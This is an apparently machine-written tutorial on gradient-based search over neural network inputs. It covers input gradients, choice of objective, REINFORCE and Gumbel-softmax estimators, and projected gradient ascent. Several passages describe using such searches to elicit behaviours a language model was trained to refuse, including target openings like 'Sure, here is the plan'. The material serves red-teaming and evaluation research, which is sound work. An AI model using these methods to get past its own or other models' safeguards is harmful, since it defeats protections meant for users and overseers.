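# Searching a neural network's inputs with gradients: how it works and where it fails

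## What the input gradient is and why it makes search feasible

Gradient-based input search is a family of methods for finding inputs that make a trained neural network behave in a chosen way. In the lecture *Gradient Ascent*, Athitsos made small changes to the pixel values of a goldfish photograph until ResNet50V2, an image classifier, labelled it a chimpanzee, although a person would still see a goldfish. Researchers use the same procedure to find images that activate a single unit inside a network, and a modified version to find text that makes a language model do something its developers trained it to refuse. Without such methods, they would have to try inputs until the behaviour appeared, which is slow when the behaviour is rare.

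A network computes its output from an input x and many stored numbers, the weights w, so it can be written as a function f(x; w). Training changes the weights. An algorithm measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, the loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. After training, a researcher can run the same calculation with the roles of w and x exchanged, holding w fixed and calculating how a small change in each component of x would affect the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents its image search in these terms, building on a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues.

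The search needs a single number to raise. That number is the objective, J(x), and the loss is its negative. For the goldfish it could be the network's logit for "chimpanzee", the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of J with respect to each component of the input, with the weights fixed:

∇J(x) = (∂J/∂x₁, ∂J/∂x₂, …, ∂J/∂xₙ)

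ResNet50V2 takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so its input gradient has 150,528 components, one for each value. If a component is positive, raising that colour value slightly would raise the objective J. Searching the inputs this way is called gradient ascent because it follows the gradient to increase J, whereas training moves against its gradient to reduce the loss.

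### The forward pass and the backward pass

A network is a long chain of simple operations. Most of them multiply numbers by weights and add up the results. Between these are nonlinear functions such as ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the whole chain from the derivatives of its operations. If x affects a, and a affects J, then the rate at which J changes with x is the rate at which J changes with a times the rate at which a changes with x. If x affects J along several routes, the rates for the routes add.

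A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to do by hand:

J(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 6·ReLU(x₁ − 2)

For the input (1, 1), the forward pass computes the output from the input, going down the middle column below. The backward pass then goes up the last column, from the output towards the input.

| Quantity | Forward pass: value | Backward pass: derivative of J with respect to it |
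|---|---|---|
| a = x₁ − x₂ + 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| b = x₁ − 2 | −1 | −6 × 0 = 0 |
| p = ReLU(a) | 1 | 2 |
| q = ReLU(b) | 0 | −6 |
| J = 2p − 6q | 2 | 1 |

The backward pass starts with the derivative of J with respect to itself, which is 1. J contains the terms 2p and −6q, so its derivatives with respect to p and q are 2 and −6. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs, such as a, and slope 0 for negative inputs, such as b, so the derivative of J is 2 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b. (ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, so software uses a conventional value there.) The input x₁ enters both a and b at a rate of 1, so its derivative is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. The input x₂ enters only a, at a rate of −1, so its derivative is 2 × (−1) = −2. The input gradient at (1, 1) is therefore (2, −2). The second neuron contributes nothing to the gradient, despite its large weight, because it is off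 at this point.

Training would use the same table. The derivative of J with respect to the first output weight (the 2) is p, which is 1. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that one backward pass can yield derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs. Any software that can train a network can therefore also compute the gradients needed to search its inputs.

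### How far the gradient holds

The gradient supports a forecast, the linear approximation. For a small change v to the input,

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v

In the example, moving by 0.25 times the gradient takes the input from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). The forecast is 2 + (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 4, and J is exactly 4. Moving by the whole gradient takes the input to (3, −1), where the forecast is 10. The first neuron does contribute 10, but the second neuron switches on once x₁ passes 2, and at this point it subtracts 6. J is therefore 4, the same as after the step a quarter as long. The highest J on this line is 6, at the kink at (2, 0), half a gradient from the start.

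Two neurons, each on or off, divide the plane of inputs into four regions, and J follows a different linear formula in each. Around (1, 1), J is 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2. Where both neurons are on, it is −4x₁ − 2x₂ + 14 and the gradient is (−4, −2), so raising x₁ now lowers J, though lowering x₂ still raises it. Where both neurons are off, J and its gradient are zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. Every network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear in this way, and the gradient describes only the piece that contains the current input. In networks with smooth nonlinearities, including most language models, the slope changes gradually instead of abruptly, but the gradient still describes the function only near the current input.

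Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, use an exact formula for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary between pieces. For each neuron, the formula divides the absolute value of the ReLU's input by the length of that value's gradient, and the smallest result is the distance. In the example, the first neuron gives 1/√2, about 0.71, and the second gives 1, so the nearest boundary is 0.71 away. That boundary is directly behind a search that follows the gradient, and the one ahead is 1.41 away. Hanin and Rolnick also trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The distance to the nearest boundary stayed between roughly 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, so the pieces get smaller as neurons are added.

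*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) examined a four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy. The 10,000 test images each lay in a different linear region, and the median distance from an image to the nearest boundary was about 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level (1/255) moves the image 0.0039, more than six times that distance.

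The gradient is very useful in practice, even though, on these figures, any visible change to an image moves it far outside its region. This is probably because crossing one boundary switches one neuron, and in a large network one neuron usually contributes little to the gradient. The two-neuron example exaggerates the effect, since a single switch there reverses the sign of a component of the gradient.

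It also matters how many boundaries lie along the way. In principle there could be very many. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) showed that deep networks can reuse computations exponentially often as depth grows, and Hanin and Rolnick cite a construction in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. The slope of a sawtooth reverses at every tooth, so a gradient would be useless beyond the nearest one. But a little random noise on the weights destroys most of the teeth, and in the networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained, a straight line through input space crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. This is reassuring but only suggestive, because the networks were small and a count of kinks doesn't measure how sharply the slope changes at each one.

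Better evidence comes from searches that take long steps and succeed. Athitsos scaled the gradient to length 1 before each step, so each step changed a typical colour value by about 0.0026 on a scale from −1 to 1. He repeated the step up to 200 times, computing a new gradient each time. Of 264 pairings of a photograph with a wrong target label, 239 ended with the classifier giving the target label. With steps ten times as long, 259 did, but the images looked noisier and differed more from the originals. Recomputing the gradient after every step lets a search continue through thousands of regions.

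### What the backward pass saves

One could estimate the same vector without a backward pass by using finite differences. To estimate each component of the gradient, one raises the matching component of the input by a small amount h, runs the network, subtracts the old output from the new one and divides by h. This takes one forward pass for each component and one for the unchanged input, or 150,529 passes for the 224 × 224 colour image. At five milliseconds per pass, a single gradient takes about twelve and a half minutes, and a search of 200 steps takes about 42 hours.

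The backward pass computes the whole gradient vector with only as much computation as a few forward passes, because it reuses intermediate results. In the example, it computed the derivative of J with respect to a, which was 2, once and used it for both x₁ and x₂. It would still compute that derivative only once if 150,528 inputs fed into a. Applying the chain rule from the inputs forward means carrying a separate set of derivatives through the network for every input component. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, a 2018 paper, states that the forward order takes d times as much computation as the backward order for d inputs, and compares the backward order to dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. The backward order has this advantage because J is a single number; with many outputs and a single input, the forward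 order would need less computation.

Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that for any function built from the four arithmetic operations, computing all the derivatives takes at most five times as much arithmetic as computing the function. ReLU is not such a function, because it has a kink, but *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) extended the principle to networks with kinks and showed that the overhead still does not depend on the number of inputs. In practice, Baydin and colleagues put the typical multiple at two to three, while the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five. Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a formula from thermodynamics. As the number of variables rose from 8 to 50, finite differences went from taking about 7 times as long as the formula itself to about 29 times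 as long, while the backward method stayed at about twice as long.

Even at a factor of five, the image gradient takes about 30,000 times less computation than finite differences. The backward pass does need more memory, because it reuses intermediate values from the forward pass (the signs of a and b, in the example), and it needs access to the network's internals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calculates that someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs needs 120,001 calls to the model for one approximate gradient of a 200 × 200 colour image. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, gives the standard names for the two kinds of access. A zeroth-order oracle returns only the value of a function at a point, and a first-order oracle returns the gradient too.

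A random change to the input typically moves J only about one five-hundredth as far as a step of equal length along the gradient, and half the time it lowers J. By the linear approximation, a change v alters J by the length of the gradient times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for a step along the gradient, but its typical size is about 0.002 for a random direction in 150,528 dimensions. Only about one random direction in 19,000 has a cosine of 0.01 or more.

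In the lecture *Optimizing inputs*, Fleuret used fifteen gradient steps to make AlexNet, an early image classifier, label a photograph of a Weimaraner dog as a "sundial". AlexNet had labelled the original correctly, and the change to the image, measured as a vector, was about 1% of the original's length. Fleuret then drew 1,000 random images at least as far from the original as the one found by gradient steps, and the label never changed. However, random sampling is the weakest alternative to gradients, and gradient-free methods that learn from earlier trials do better. Images also suit gradient search unusually well because pixels can change by tiny amounts, while the discrete tokens that make up text cannot.

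### Reading the gradient and following it

Researchers use the input gradient in two ways that are easy to confuse because Simonyan and colleagues introduced both for large image classifiers in the same paper. First, they started from a blank image and repeatedly changed it in the direction of the gradient until it scored highly for a class. Second, they computed the gradient of the class score once for a given photograph and displayed the size of its components as a map over the pixels. They read this saliency map as an explanation because large components mark the pixels where the smallest change has the largest effect on the score.

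Such maps carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with a network that had never trained on object positions, and reached an error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%. But a gradient describes the network only near one input, which limits what it can explain. In the two-neuron example, the gradient at (1, 1) implies that increasing x₁ raises J, but this stops being true at x₁ = 2. Lee and colleagues object that derivatives in deep networks are unstable between neighbouring inputs, so explanations based on them are unstable too.

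The method has the same difficulty in language models. The Jacobian lens, a recent technique for translating a model's internal states into words, averages derivatives over many prompts and positions, but *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that each derivative holds only near the point where it is taken. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) instead freezes the nonlinear parts of a model at their values for one input, which leaves a linear map that reproduces the model's output for that input almost exactly. Unlike the ordinary gradient, this map leaves out how the frozen parts would shift if the input changed, which is information that a search needs.

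Following the gradient in a search is more forgiving than reading it as a saliency map. The direction only has to be good enough for the next step, and a forward pass afterwards measures whether J went up. In the example, the full step was forecast to reach 10 but reached only 4. One evaluation of J was enough to detect the error, and half the step would have reached 6. A saliency map comes with no such test. A search also produces an input rather than just a derivative, and anyone who has the network can run that input to check the value of J.

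## Turning a behaviour into a number that can be differentiated

A gradient search returns inputs that score highly on the objective, but these may not produce the behaviour the researcher had in mind. In *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of strange behaviours in language models, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find prompts that elicit behaviours such as encouraging self-harm. A second model judged the responses, and under its first set of instructions it counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated searches often exploit such flaws in the scoring rule, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit.

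An image classifier already computes a logit for each label, so a researcher can use that logit as the number to differentiate. A language model has no output that represents "encourages the user to break the law", so the researcher has to construct a number from quantities the model does compute.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework for searching text inputs, give a general form for the problem. Written as an objective to raise, it is

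J(t) = −Σᵢ L(M(pᵢ ⊕ t ⊕ sᵢ), yᵢ)

Here t is the text to search for, pᵢ and sᵢ are fixed texts before and after it, ⊕ joins them, M is the model, yᵢ is a target and L is the loss. Summing over several surrounding texts favours a t that works in all of them. The framework includes 16 losses, which use quantities such as a model's logits, its internal activations or the verdict of a judge model. A researcher can combine these losses in a weighted sum.

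### Objectives that need one forward pass

A language model computes logits too, one for each token in the fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments in which it reads and writes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1. For a class or token c with logit z_c,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The most common objectives are these:

| Objective | J(x) | What else can raise it |
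|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_c | Anything that raises all the logits, rivals included |
| Log-probability | log p_c = z_c − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | Removing evidence for the rivals |
| Margin over a rival k | z_c − z_k | Lowering z_k while a third class wins |
| Activation | h_k(x) for one unit, or d · h(x) for a direction d | Other patterns to which the unit responds |
| Reward-model score | r(x, y) for a prompt x and response y | Features that the reward model overrates |
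| Log-likelihood of a target text | Σₜ log p(yₜ ∣ x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) | Prompts that ask for those exact words |

If the aim is to change a classifier's label, the most direct choice is the margin, which is the wanted class's logit minus the largest other logit, because it is positive exactly when the wanted class comes first. For example, if the wanted class has a logit of 5 and the only other class has 7, a change to the input that moves them to 8 and 12 raises the wanted logit by 3 but lowers the wanted class's probability from 12% to 1.8%. The margin falls from −2 to −4. The margin has a kink wherever the class with the largest other logit changes. For an image meant to show what a class looks like, the logit may still be better, since a search can raise the log-probability just by removing signs of the other classes.

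An activation is a useful objective when a researcher already suspects that some unit or direction inside the model goes with the behaviour. Ben-Tov and Sharif give the example of a loss that moves activations along a chosen direction, such as one that earlier research had linked to refusals. The search then scores inputs by that activation and cannot confirm that it goes with the behaviour. For a ReLU unit, the value entering the ReLU is a safer objective than the output, because its gradient does not vanish when the unit is off.

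A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to give a prompt and response a single score. The score can reflect preferences that log-probabilities miss. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One reward model put "LOVE" and "felicity" near the top. When they used the log-probabilities of fine-tuned language models instead, common words such as "The" and "A" ranked highest, although they note that another prompt might have given more comparable answers. Rankings also differed among the ten reward models they tested, including between some from the same developer, so replacing one reward model with another changes the objective.

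### Saturation

The probability p_c looks like a natural objective, but it changes very little when it is close to 0 or 1. Its derivative with respect to its own logit is p_c(1 − p_c). The derivative of log p_c is 1 − p_c. With two classes, the values are:

| z_c − z_k | p_c | Derivative of p_c | Derivative of log p_c | Derivative of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99995 | 1 |
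| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

When the wanted class is 10 logits behind, raising its logit by 1 adds only 0.00008 to its probability but almost exactly 1 to its log-probability. Most searches start in this situation because the behaviour is rare. The log-probability saturates only when the wanted class is far ahead, by which time the search has succeeded. The margin never saturates, so a search that uses it will keep increasing the wanted class's lead even after that lead is large enough.

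The gradients of p_c and log p_c with respect to the input point in the same direction, because

∇p_c = p_c ∇log p_c

A search that rescales each step to a fixed length, as Athitsos's did, would therefore take the same steps with either objective until rounding errors interfered. For example, half-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to zero at a gap of 18 logits. The choice of objective matters more when it adds up several terms. Suppose one prompt gives the wanted token a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and another gives it 0.5. If the objective is a sum of probabilities, the second prompt has about 5,500 times as much influence on the direction of the step. With a sum of log-probabilities, the first prompt has twice as much influence, so the step depends more on the prompt that is furthest from success.

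Taking a logarithm at the output does not prevent saturation deeper in the network. Language models also use softmax in their attention layers, where it sets how much each position draws on the others. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a small transformer whose attention is almost entirely on one position. The model's error stays well above zero, but the gradient for its parameters becomes exponentially small because every path from the error back to the parameters passes through a saturated softmax. An input gradient that had to pass through the same softmax would also shrink.

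### Behaviours that appear only in sampled text

A language model writes by computing a probability for every token, drawing one at random, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text. Let R(y) be the score of a complete response y, for instance 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The number of interest is usually the average score over all the responses that the model might give:

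J(x) = Σ_y p(y ∣ x) R(y)

If each response is scored 1 when it shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, the average score is the chance that a sampled response shows the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this the elicitation probability of the prompt. *p1* (2026), which searches for better system prompts, uses the same kind of average but also takes it over a set of user questions.

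Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible responses of ten tokens. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that no efficient general method exists, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. For models that write one token at a time, finding the total probability of all texts that meet a condition is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This holds even for simple conditions, such as what comes last in a text of fixed length. Researchers therefore estimate the average from samples, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) does to measure how often a model states each possible outcome.

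The score of a single sampled response has no useful gradient with respect to the prompt, because sampling breaks the chain of derivatives. Drawing a token is equivalent to adding random noise to the logits and taking the token with the largest total. A tiny change to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors of real numbers that stand for tokens inside the model, moves the logits slightly, but with the same noise the chosen token almost always stays the same. The derivative of this choice is therefore zero almost everywhere, as *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) points out, and it doesn't exist at the rare points where the chosen token changes. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes objectives that involve such sampling as nondifferentiable. J(x) does have a gradient with respect to the embeddings, however, because it is a weighted sum of smooth probabilities.

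#### Scoring a fixed target text

The fix that takes the least compute is to avoid sampling. The researcher writes a response that would count as the behaviour and searches for a prompt that makes that response likely. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call this string elicitation. Every token of the response is known in advance, so the model can compute all their probabilities in one forward pass, and one backward pass gives the exact gradient of the log-likelihood.

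The drawback is that a single text represents all the responses that would count as the behaviour. If a prompt produces the behaviour 30% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, each wording has a probability of only 0.03%.

Averaging the log-probability over tokens can also hide a serious error in a long target. Suppose a target has 200 tokens and the model gives 199 of them a probability near 1, but gives the word "not" a probability of 0.01. The average loss is only 0.023, which looks close to perfect, but the model will almost always write something with the opposite meaning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for one class of transformers. As certain sequences get longer, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights goes to zero, even though the model copies the sequence wrongly. Checking the least likely token as well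 as the average would reveal the mistake.

#### The score-function estimator

The second repair keeps the true objective and estimates its gradient from samples. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of J is itself an average over responses:

∇J(x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (R(yₙ) − b) ∇log p(yₙ ∣ x)

This is REINFORCE, which *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces to Williams in 1992. The model writes N responses, each response is treated as a fixed target text, and its gradient is weighted by its score. R can be anything that returns a number, including a person's verdict or the result of running a program. The baseline b is usually an average score, commonly that of the other N − 1 responses. Subtracting it can reduce the gradient's variance, and leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on yₙ.

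Variance is the main drawback, and it is worst for rare behaviours. In the simplest case, a single token decides whether the behaviour occurs, and it occurs with probability q. Without a baseline, the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate is √((1 − q)/q) times the true derivative. For q = 0.001 this is about 32, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 samples. At that probability, about 90% of batches of 100 responses contain no instance of the behaviour, and the estimate is zero or, with a fixed baseline, mostly noise. A baseline equal to q removes all of the variance when q is 0.5, but only about 0.2% of it when q is 0.001.

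Most recent work on these objectives uses them to train models, so it takes gradients with respect to weights. The same identity holds for inputs, and some of the results carry over. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that how a method scales its scores changes which objective it maximises. Plain REINFORCE maximises the average success rate t. GRPO, a popular method that compares several responses to the same question, approximately maximises the average of arcsin(√t). This function's slope is 1 at a success rate of 50% and about 16 at 0.1%, so hard questions count for more, much as they do with log-probabilities.

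Other researchers apply the estimator to a second model that writes the prompts. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, trained a generator to describe categories of user queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. They sampled queries from each category, scored the target model's responses with a reward model, and used the combined score to update the generator. *p1* trains its prompt writer in a similar way. Neither method needs derivatives of the target model, so both work when only its outputs are available, but neither uses the information in its input gradient.

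Better sampling can help when the behaviour almost never appears. The speaker in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes drawing responses from a separate proposal model, which gives a smoother reward and a lower bound on how strongly the target model tends towards the behaviour. The usual way to obtain a bound of this type is Jensen's inequality. For a proposal distribution s(y) restricted to responses with R(y) > 0,

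log J(x) ≥ average over y from s of [log R(y) + log p(y ∣ x) − log s(y)]

The proposal model generates examples of the behaviour, and the target model is used only to compute how likely it was to write them. The bound is loose when these examples differ from what the target model would write when showing the behaviour. If s always returns the same text with a score of 1, the bound reduces to the fixed-target objective.

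#### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

The third repair replaces the sampled token with a mixture of tokens that changes smoothly with the logits. The weight of token i in the mixture is

wᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where the gᵢ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. The model receives the mixture of the tokens' embeddings as its next input, and derivatives can pass through it. As τ goes to zero, the mixture approaches an ordinary sampled token, as *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) sets out.

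Lowering the temperature τ brings the weights closer to a real token but usually shrinks the gradient. Suppose two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the derivative of the first weight with respect to its logit is 0.20. The next step then continues from a blend of two tokens, a kind of input absent from the model's training. At τ = 0.1 the first weight is 0.99995, which is nearly a real token, but the derivative has fallen to 0.00045 because of the same saturation problem as before. The derivative is large only when the scores are nearly equal, and it peaks at 1/(4τ) when they tie. *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026), which applies the relaxation to generated sequences, explains that as the temperature falls, the average gradient stays finite but comes from increasingly rare events with increasingly large gradients,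 so its variance grows without limit.

Some methods start with a high temperature and lower it. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), lowering it too quickly severely damaged the results. *UniRL* (2025) instead uses a straight-through variant for image tokens, with a real token in the forward pass and the derivative of the mixture in the backward pass. The model therefore never receives a mixture, but the gradient is that of a different function from the one that produced the output.

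Either way, a forward pass on real text has to confirm the result. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) builds this check into its method, which searches over a model's response while keeping the prompt fixed. The method uses the gradient of a reward to adjust the response's logits, then draws a new first token from them. If the token differs from the old one, the model regenerates the rest of the response, and the method keeps the new version only if its reward is higher.

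### Long reasoning, tools and environments

Many current language models write out long reasoning before they answer. Let r be the reasoning and a the answer that counts as the behaviour. Then J(x) is the average of p(a ∣ x, r) over sampled reasoning, and its gradient has two parts:

∇J(x) = average of ∇p(a ∣ x, r) + average of p(a ∣ x, r) ∇log p(r ∣ x)

The first part measures how the prompt affects the answer once the reasoning is fixed, and the second measures how the prompt affects the reasoning. *GREATERPROMPT* (2025), a toolkit for improving prompts, has a model generate its reasoning, computes a loss from the logits of the final answer and sends the gradient back to the prompt tokens. This extends the target-text approach to reasoning models, but when the reasoning is sampled, it gives only the first part. If the reasoning ends by stating a conclusion, the model will nearly always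 repeat it as the answer, whatever the prompt was. The first part is then close to zero, and the method misses most of the prompt's influence. Including the reasoning in the target text would capture that influence, but it would make the target much longer and more arbitrary.

REINFORCE handles both parts, and it also works when the model calls tools or acts in an outside environment. A search engine's responses depend on the prompt only through what the model wrote, so the estimator needs derivatives of log p only for the model's own tokens. But the estimate gets noisier as runs get longer. Each token adds a random term to ∇log p, and because these terms are uncorrelated, their variances add. If tokens contribute about equally, a 10,000-token run needs roughly 100 times as many samples as a 100-token run for the same precision. Each sample also takes longer to produce, particularly if the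 model has to wait for a program to run or a website to respond.

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation has the most trouble with long runs. A change to an early mixture changes the input to every later step, so errors build up along the sequence, and the backward pass requires storing intermediate values for the whole run. The relaxation can't pass through a tool call at all, because a tool such as a Python interpreter can't execute a command that is 73% one word and 27% another. The researcher has to either round the mixture to real text, which breaks the chain of derivatives, or train a differentiable substitute for the tool and search against that.

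### Where the objective and the behaviour come apart

Target texts are popular because their gradients are exact and take little compute to calculate, but a model can begin with the target words and then do something else. Suppose the target is "Sure, here is the plan". One prompt produces a full plan 30% of the time, but with 1,000 equally common openings, so the target opening has a probability of only 0.03%. A second prompt produces the target opening 1% of the time, always followed by a refusal. The objective ranks the second prompt far above the first, although the second never produces the behaviour. Li and colleagues met this problem when they used an agreeable opening as the target, and they added a judge model to check that the rest of the response was consistent with that opening.

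A prompt can also produce the target text without revealing anything interesting. Li and colleagues trained a model to write prompts for given target texts. Further training on the log-likelihood of the targets improved the average score from −1.229 to −0.922, but the diversity of the prompts, measured by their entropy, fell from 0.897 to 0.400. Many prompts had become versions of "repeat after me", which counted as successes under the objective because the target model did write the words. To counter this, Li and colleagues penalised strategies that earlier rounds of training had found. Rahn and colleagues instead used a filter model that measures how explicitly a query asks for the bad behaviour.

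Another of Li and colleagues' additions was a term for fluency, because searches over text often return gibberish. For a single prompt, the combined objective is

J(x) = log p(y ∣ x) + β log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the prompt itself. With β = 1, Bayes' rule makes the highest-scoring prompt the one most likely to have come before the target text. This makes the result more readable, but an ordinary request to repeat a sentence is fluent too.

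Using a judge model instead of a target text allows many wordings to count, but the result still depends on what the judge accepts. Li and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model support common misconceptions, such as the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. One prompt they found was a first-person account by someone who has just been bitten, and the model answered that the transformation was beginning. Li and colleagues present this response as a hallucination, and it fits the rubric because it supports the false claim. But it also reads like the continuation of a horror story, so it is little evidence of whether the model would give the same answer to a factual question.

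Judges are also harder to search against directly. Li and colleagues found that training on the judge's score in one stage worked significantly worse than first finding a response that scored well, then finding a prompt to elicit it. The second stage is a target-text search, but the target comes from the judge's criteria, so no one has to guess its wording.

### Testing an objective before the search

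A researcher can catch many of these failures with little effort by scoring inputs whose behaviour is already known. The researcher first writes the objective as a formula or a program, including the exact target text or the instructions for the judge. They then collect some inputs that produce the behaviour and some that don't, checking each by sampling responses and reading them. The objective should rank the inputs that produce the behaviour above those that don't. With 20 of each, there are 400 pairs to compare, and the misranked pairs are worth reading one by one.

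The choice of negative cases matters most. Random prompts are too easy, since almost any objective will rank them low. More informative negatives are prompts that make the model start with the target words and then refuse, ask it to repeat a sentence, or lead it to discuss the behaviour without showing it. The positives should include responses worded very differently from the target. A judge that gives only a few distinct scores will produce many ties. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) warns that ties can bias estimates of how often severe responses occur. In a search, ties also make it impossible to tell which of two failed prompts came closer. Using the judge's probability of answering "yes", as Li and colleagues did, gives a finer scale.

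Published tools include similar checks. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared scores from *Bloom*, a tool for measuring chosen behaviours, with hand-labelled judgments and found a strong correlation. The scores also reliably separated ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. This is good evidence that the scores are suitable for measurement, but a search needs a more reliable objective because it looks for the inputs with the highest scores, which include those on which the score is most wrong.

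Chowdhury and colleagues therefore tested their judge on what the search found. A person labelled transcripts that had scored highly under a draft rubric, and a language model revised the rubric wherever the judge and the person disagreed. They repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the person's. The same loop works for any objective. A short trial search supplies new negative cases, and the full search should start only once the objective ranks those correctly too.

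## Searching continuous inputs such as images

Once the objective has passed such tests, the search over images is a short loop of code. A colour value can be any number in a range, so the search can follow the gradient directly. The researcher still has to choose how far to move at each step and which images to allow.

### Projected gradient ascent

The standard method is projected gradient ascent. Papers on fooling classifiers usually call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though they use it to raise the classifier's loss.

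1. Choose a starting input x₀, such as a photograph, a photograph with a little random noise, or noise alone.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient g = ∇J(x).
3. Move the input by αd, where α is the step size and d is a direction calculated from g.
4. Project the result onto the allowed set, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed input.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until J is high enough or the budget runs out.
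6. Start again from another random point, and keep the best input from all the runs.

Projection is simple for the usual limits. If colour values must lie between 0 and 1, projection sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If no colour value may differ from the original photograph's by more than ε, it also reduces any larger change to ε. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, it scales any longer change down to length ε.

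Researchers choose different details for these steps. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from pure noise, used the gradient of the log-probability itself as d, and stopped when the network gave the wanted class a probability above 0.9. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested small classifiers of clothing images with a search that started at a random point within ε of each photograph, changed every pixel by 0.25ε per step for 20 steps, and ran three times.

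The two-neuron function J(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 6·ReLU(x₁ − 2) shows how the loop works. Suppose each input must stay within 1.5 of its value at (1, 1), so between −0.5 and 2.5. Each step adds 0.6 to an input if its derivative is positive and subtracts 0.6 if it is negative.

| Step | Input after projection | J | Gradient at that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| 1 | (1.6, 0.4) | 4.4 | (2, −2) |
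| 2 | (2.2, −0.2) | 5.6 | (−4, −2) |
| 3 | (1.6, −0.5) | 6.2 | (2, −2) |
| 4 | (2.2, −0.5) | 6.2 | (−4, −2) |
| 5 | (1.6, −0.5) | 6.2 | (2, −2) |

At step 3 the second input would have gone to −0.8, but the projection moved it back to −0.5. After that, the search jumps back and forth across the kink at x₁ = 2 and never improves. The highest value of J among the allowed inputs is 7, at (2, −0.5). Halving the step size to 0.3 takes J to 6.8.

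A search that started at (0, 2) would not move, because both neurons are off there and the gradient is zero. Such points fill two-ninths of the allowed square, so one random start fails 22% of the time, but three independent starts all fail about 1% of the time.

### The best direction under each limit

Under the linear approximation, a step v changes J by g · v = Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ. The best step is the allowed v that makes this sum largest, so it depends on the limit placed on v.

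Under a Euclidean limit, v can have any direction but its length is at most ε. The sum is largest when v points along the gradient, where the cosine of the angle between them is 1:

v = ε g / ‖g‖₂, which raises J by ε‖g‖₂

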